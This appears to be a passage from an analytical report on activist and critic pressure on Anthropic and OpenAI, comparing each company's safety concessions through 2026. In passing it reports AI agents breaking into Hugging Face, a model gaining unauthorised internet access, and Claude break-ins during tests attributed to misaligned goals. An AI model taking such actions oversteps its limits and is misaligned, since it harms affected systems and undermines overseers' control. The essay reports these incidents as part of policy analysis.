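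A protester named Hu gave the journalist Michel Justen the reason: "we actually like these people". Hu respected them as thoughtful and careful, but added that plenty of well-meaning people have done great damage through naivety or motivated reasoning. Raemon thinks that Amodei has real convictions and is willing to stand up for some important principles. Zarkesh credits Amodei with "an immense care for the world". Demonstrators outside an oil company's annual meeting probably wouldn't speak about its chief executive this way.

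Written criticism of Anthropic is friendly too. CA23 begins with six arguments in Anthropic's favour, including that its models are obviously better behaved than OpenAI's in ordinary ways. Mowshowitz writes that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough.

This looks like a limited form of the protection that the insurance view predicts. These people still protested and published, but goodwill affected what they said and kept them from treating a mistaken strategy as proof of bad character. In Godfrey's terms, they thought Anthropic was doing harm without a guilty mind.

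It may also be partly calculated. Raemon wants Anthropic's employees to spend their time arguing with their leaders or lobbying politicians, and insults are unlikely to persuade them. Tadepalli considered and rejected this defence. As an organiser of the University of California graduate students' strike in 2022, Tadepalli had found that students could protest forcefully against the university while staying on good terms with their own professors, who understood that it wasn't personal. Whichever of them is right, a company full of people who share the activists' fears gives activists an audience they would not have at a company whose staff thought those fears silly.

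Fear, as well as goodwill, may keep some of Anthropic's critics quiet. Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, has said that some groups privately agreed with the MisAnthropic Statement but were afraid to sign it. Hendrycks isn't a neutral witness, since he wanted as many signatures as possible, and silent agreement is almost impossible to check. But his claim is plausible, because a small research group may hope for donations from Anthropic's newly rich employees or need the company's help to study its models. If he is right, the list of signatories understates how many people object to Anthropic, because the company's money and influence kept some of them from signing.

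The campaign does not seem to have swayed investors, who bought the shares for a record total the day after the statement appeared. Nobody can say whether it lowered the price slightly. The buyers may have trusted Anthropic's promises, or they may have thought, as some of the protesters did, that the company would put winning first.

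## Whether Anthropic has given way more than its rivals

Anthropic has made real concessions since 2024, but so has OpenAI. Neither company has agreed to stop building more capable AI, which is what their harshest critics want. The record is too short to show whether companies that promise more give in to pressure more easily, but it allows a rough comparison of what critics asked for, what they got, and who else was pushing for the same things.

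### Why a safety-branded developer might give way

Anthropic is a safety-branded developer, meaning an AI company that presents its care about AI risk as a central reason to trust, join or buy from it. People who joined for that reason may leave if they stop believing it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then nearly always take more interest in the practice. Anthropic's staff could use the same leverage against it, and some have already asked whether it should stop training better models even if its competitors carry on.

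This leverage may be weaker than it sounds. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices whether or not they care about them. Employees who own shares in Anthropic, which is worth more than $1 trillion, also have a good reason to stay.

Customers have some power too. A hospital that chose Claude because it trusted Anthropic with patients' records could choose another model if it lost that trust. The QuitGPT boycott suggested that consumers will switch quickly, although then they switched to Claude.

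Critics also don't need to convince Anthropic's leaders that the danger is real, an advantage that activists at an oil company's annual meeting rarely have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, the chief executive argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable.

### Why it might resist

Anthropic's leaders can answer almost any demand to slow down with the company's usual argument that a less careful developer would take its place. Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Unlike tobacco executives, Anthropic's leaders can sincerely claim that the people their product might harm would be worse off if the company closed, so they may find it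 easier to refuse critics with a clear conscience.

Activists can't outvote the founders either. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, a special class of shares will let the founders run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that is supposed to guard its mission. At most companies, a large minority vote for a shareholder resolution can frighten managers who might lose their jobs, but Anthropic's founders have less to fear from such a vote.

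The most general reason to expect companies to resist activists is what they would lose by giving in. Animal advocates have won many concessions from food companies. Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, which funds many of their campaigns, counted about 3,000 new corporate animal welfare policies in a decade, and 88 percent of the companies that had promised to stop using eggs from caged hens by the end of 2022 had done so. In 2023 a researcher who had studied several social movements urged AI safety groups to copy these campaigns. AI safety already had policy experts at one extreme and a few protesters at the other, but no organisation with permanent staff to press particular companies for particular changes.

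A former campaigner at The Humane League, an animal welfare charity, agreed about the gap but doubted that the tactic would transfer. In the campaigner's experience, companies mostly followed a simple rule:

give in if the expected cost of the campaign ≥ the cost of meeting the demand

A food company that changes its egg supplier pays a known percentage more for one ingredient, and a medium-sized campaign can easily cost it more than that. An AI developer that falls behind its rivals might lose most of its future business, so the cost of a concession may have no upper limit.

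Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 percent more than in the second, according to Mowshowitz. A boycott that cost it 1 percent of a quarter's sales would cost about $170 million. If a six-week delay set back all its growth by six weeks, its revenue at any given time would be about 16 percent lower, or roughly $2.6 billion a quarter at the third quarter's level. This estimate is too high, because Anthropic would go on selling its existing models during a delay. But even if the true figure were a fifth as large, the delay would cost Anthropic more than the boycott.

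The researcher reasonably replied that if falling behind by a few months is so damaging, activists who can slow a company down even slightly have a powerful threat. The campaigner accepted the point and became less sure that campaigns would fail. Street protesters don't slow training runs, however. Engineers are best placed to do that, which is another reason staff matter more than customers here.

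The campaigner also worried about what activists would ask for. Food companies happily promised to care about animal welfare but were much more reluctant to commit to a named standard, since anyone could check whether they had met it. AI safety groups had few standards to name, and no trusted body to certify that a developer had met them.

### What Anthropic has changed

Anthropic's clearest concession was an easy one. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened to take back the vested shares of departing employees who refused to sign a promise never to criticise it. Anthropic's severance agreements sometimes barred criticism too, and some did not make clear that signers could mention the clause. In July 2024 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had begun removing such clauses in June and would not enforce the old ones against anyone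 who raised safety concerns. The change was substantive, and former employees who criticise the company now have less to fear from it. But OpenAI, which had behaved worse, had by then released most of its own former staff from their promises.

The February 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) went against what safety critics wanted. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, but the revision dropped that language.

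Anthropic blamed a combination of problems. It had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, but the tests proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. Politicians had also become more interested in competition than in safety. Finally, there were safeguards Anthropic couldn't achieve alone. It cited the research organisation RAND's view that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was not yet possible.

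As GovAI explains, the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause.

How much Anthropic gave up depends on how binding the old commitment was. Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a defence by the Anthropic employee who led the revision, stresses that the company could always change the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if its competitors didn't make similar ones. The first version allowed this only in an extreme emergency, but the second also allowed it if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Critics reply that few people read the policy that way. Some remember employees telling them that the RSP was an explicit commitment they should hold the company to, unlike vaguer statements about not pushing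 the frontier. GovAI agrees that Anthropic let this impression stand.

The revision mostly changed what Anthropic promised to do with future models and did not weaken any safeguard already in force. GovAI came to prefer that Anthropic back away from the old commitment honestly rather than break it later, though it thought the company could have replaced it with less demanding ones, such as minimum spending on its safety goals. Anthropic said it made the change because of cost and competition, whereas companies sometimes promise less because critics have attacked them over a promise. At most, the episode shows that fear of being called a hypocrite was not enough to make Anthropic keep its best-known commitment.

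Anthropic has since given outsiders more access. In March 2026 GovAI complained that the company was still "grading its own homework", because the new policy required independent review only in narrow circumstances. That September, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started work. Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it is less independent of the industry than METR.

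METR's first report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers when Anthropic had removed something. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's.

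The changes closest to what the Ban RSI protesters wanted came on 30 November 2026, eleven days after their rally. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to making them safer. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use any new frontier model for research on improving future models for 14 days after training it.

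The protesters had asked Anthropic to give up such research altogether. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was almost speechless at how little the company had offered. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 instead of stopping. Häggström now thought 85 would have been more accurate. Even if six more generations of Claude came before AI became uncontrollable, the waiting periods would add only 84 days.

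According to a Reuters report relayed in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a developer trained a new frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of this research for about 16 percent of its time as the best available, while a 90-day wait would keep it out until its successor was ready. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't think the company had made a ruinous sacrifice.

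Still, Anthropic's six-week delay went further than the company had led people to expect. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that, apart from admitting evaluators, Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.

Anthropic has also changed its position on federal law. Mowshowitz quotes Cimino's promise to rewrite the part of the leaked draft bill that would have overridden state laws, so that states could, for example, still set standards for independent evaluators. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that a federal bill should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz, who had called the October draft unacceptable, strongly agreed. For now the concession is verbal, but it will become substantive if Anthropic's lobbyists press for a bill that matches Amodei's position.

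### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI's largest concession was over who controls it. In December 2024 it announced plans to free its business from its founding nonprofit's control. In the open letter of April 2025, former employees, Nobel laureates and others asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, a decision it said it made after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

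The change was substantive, though smaller than the letter's signatories wanted. When OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's board but held only about a quarter of the shares. OpenAI also dropped the caps on investors' profits, which were meant to leave any enormous gains to the nonprofit. Critics helped bring about this outcome, but they did so by appealing to officials who could have sued to block the restructuring. Baron's definition of private politics excludes government, so this was at best a mixture of private and public pressure.

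OpenAI gave way faster over its Pentagon contract, which it signed at the end of February 2026. Users and some of its staff reacted angrily, and within days of signing, the company added explicit language against using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the deal.

OpenAI has also paused some of its training twice. In August 2026, about a month after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Axios reported that OpenAI would pause some of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks and rewrite its safety rules. Then, from 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and testing its most capable models because one of them had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains frontier models without live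 internet access, can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and requires a written argument that a model is safe before staff can use it.

These pauses were short, but they interrupted work already under way, whereas Anthropic postponed work that hadn't begun. It is hard to say which was the greater sacrifice. Anthropic's delay was several times longer, and the company chose it without facing an emergency of its own.

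### Critics, incidents and officials as causes

| Change | Did conduct change? | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Ended exit clauses, 2024 | Yes | Scandal at OpenAI, then critics |
| Dropped pause commitment, February 2026 | Not immediately | Cost, and rivals without similar limits |
| Admitted evaluators, September 2026 | Yes | Faster AI progress, OpenAI's incident |
| Delayed training, added 14-day wait, November 2026 | Yes, modestly | Unclear |
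| Softened stance on state laws, October–November 2026 | Not yet | Critics, after a leak |
| **OpenAI** | | |
| Released former staff from exit clauses, 2024 | Yes | Press |
| Kept nonprofit control, 2025 | Yes, partly | Attorneys general, with critics' help |
| Amended Pentagon contract, 2026 | In the contract's wording | Users and staff |
| Paused training, August–October 2026 | Yes | Incidents |
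| Adopted new safety rules, 2026 | Yes | Incidents |

Critics seem to have had the most influence when their demands were specific and easy to meet, as with the exit clauses and the contract wording. Harder changes mostly followed incidents or pressure from officials. Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The essay presents the attack as a warning to every frontier company, so a failure at OpenAI helped change Anthropic's policy.

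A company's own account of its motives is weak evidence. Starbucks' managers worried that giving in to one group would attract others, and Anthropic has the same reason to describe every concession as its own idea. The November delay is the hardest case to judge. It came less than two weeks after the MisAnthropic Statement and the rally, and Amodei had already heard similar questions from employees. But reassigning more than 100 engineers takes time, and Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September. The protests may have affected the timing or size of the announcement without causing the decision.

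Amodei has admitted some mistakes when challenged. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, published nine criticisms of Anthropic. One was about a letter to Congress, later walked back, that attributed Claude's break-ins during tests to a misconfiguration instead of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled this letter, the draft bill and one other episode better, but defended the RSP revision as necessary flexibility. Amodei then listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, such as strict filters on biological questions, a delayed model and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz agrees that these were expensive but suspects that other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several of them.

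The number of rows in the table is weak evidence of which company gives way more readily. Critics asked the two companies for different things, and, as discussed earlier, activists choose targets they expect to yield. OpenAI also had worse incidents, so it had more to correct.

### Demands put to several developers at once

A fairer test is how companies respond to the same request. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 AI companies to promise to publish a policy on severe risks by February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs before the summit. Anthropic thinks its example encouraged the other two, which is plausible, since both followed within months. Meta published its policy just before the deadline. xAI had released only a draft by then and didn't finish it until August 2025.

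Companies that said more about safety were therefore quicker to comply, but Anthropic didn't have to change anything because it had already done what the governments were asking. A more demanding part of the Seoul text commits companies not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below the limits they have set. Anthropic's public list of voluntary commitments, updated in July 2026, still links the revised RSP to the Seoul pledge, though a strict reader could object that Anthropic had just dropped its own version of that promise. But each company sets its own limits, so any of the 16 could move a limit instead of breaking the pledge.

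The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, asks independent experts to grade the leading developers on safety. Anthropic came first in each of the institute's first three AI Safety Index reports, but its lead shrank. Anthropic rose from a C in December 2024 to a C+ in July 2025 and stayed there that December. OpenAI rose from a D+ to a C and then a C+, and Google DeepMind from a D+ to a C− and then a C. If a concession means a change towards what critics want, the two rivals conceded more than Anthropic over that year. They also had more room to improve, and the institute changed its method between reports, so some of the movement in grades may not reflect changes in the companies' conduct.

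OpenAI also does better than Anthropic on one item in the index. As of July 2025, it was the only developer that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and the institute noted that it had done so only after the scandal over its exit agreements. The damage to its reputation seems to have made OpenAI more forthcoming on this point than Anthropic, whose reputation was better. This resembles King's finding that boycotts work best on companies whose reputations have already suffered.

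In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026, six governments and ten companies promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so signing was a largely symbolic concession. Anthropic made the same concession as OpenAI. One might expect Meta to be missing from a list of companies that present themselves as responsible, but not Google.

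The companies differed more clearly on state legislation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, while Anthropic came to favour it after lawmakers amended it, so the legislators conceded more than Anthropic did. Elon Musk, who owns xAI and had promised much less than Anthropic, supported the bill. Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it in 2025. That law requires large developers to publish their safety policies. Leicht, in *Anthropic Against Itself*, doubts that Anthropic's support did much to help SB 53 become law, but the endorsement put the company on record in favour of binding rules.

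The latest proposal for shared limits came from OpenAI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published data on how well the company's models predict text after the first stage of training. Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure, and not cross each limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published matching data within weeks but warned that the measure does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which gives models many of their practical skills. If the two companies agree on limits, each will have less reason to say that slowing down would only help the other, an assurance that activists could not have given them.

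### The Pentagon's demand

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon pressed the company to go back on its promises. This wasn't private politics, because the government was a customer with legal powers, but it bears on whether Anthropic gives way easily in general or only to people who want it to keep its word.

Anthropic sold Claude to the US military on condition that nobody used it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and threatened to cut the company off. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that discourages other military contractors from using its products. OpenAI signed its own contract the day Hegseth announced the decision. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) includes the label in a timeline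 of how the company's warnings about AI were turned against it.

Anthropic's public limits probably made it harder for the company to yield, because its employees and customers knew about them and everyone would have seen it abandon them under a threat. The surge in Claude downloads after Anthropic refused suggests some commercial reward, although the company couldn't have counted on it. None of this rules out the simpler explanation that its leaders thought the two uses were wrong and would have refused even if they had never said so publicly.

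Anthropic had been more accommodating when none of its stated limits was at risk. Leicht recounts that after attacks from the Trump administration in 2025, Anthropic issued a statement about how much it agreed with the administration and a press release stressing its interest in building in America. Companies often offer activists symbolic concessions like these.

The RSP revision complicates this account because Anthropic published it in the same week as the ultimatum. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* describes the revision as coming amid the Pentagon's threats. The revision was probably not a concession to the Pentagon, because Hegseth wanted fewer limits on how the military used Claude, and a promise to pause training did not affect those limits. Kaplan also gave a different reason at the time, telling *Time* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to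 stop training AI models".

In the same week, Anthropic kept one specific public commitment despite serious consequences and dropped another. Both were prominent, so publicity alone can't explain the difference. Anthropic kept its limits on military use after an opponent demanded that it abandon them by a fixed date, when giving in would have been an obvious surrender. It dropped the pause commitment before any model had clearly triggered it, so critics never had an occasion to demand that the company pause.
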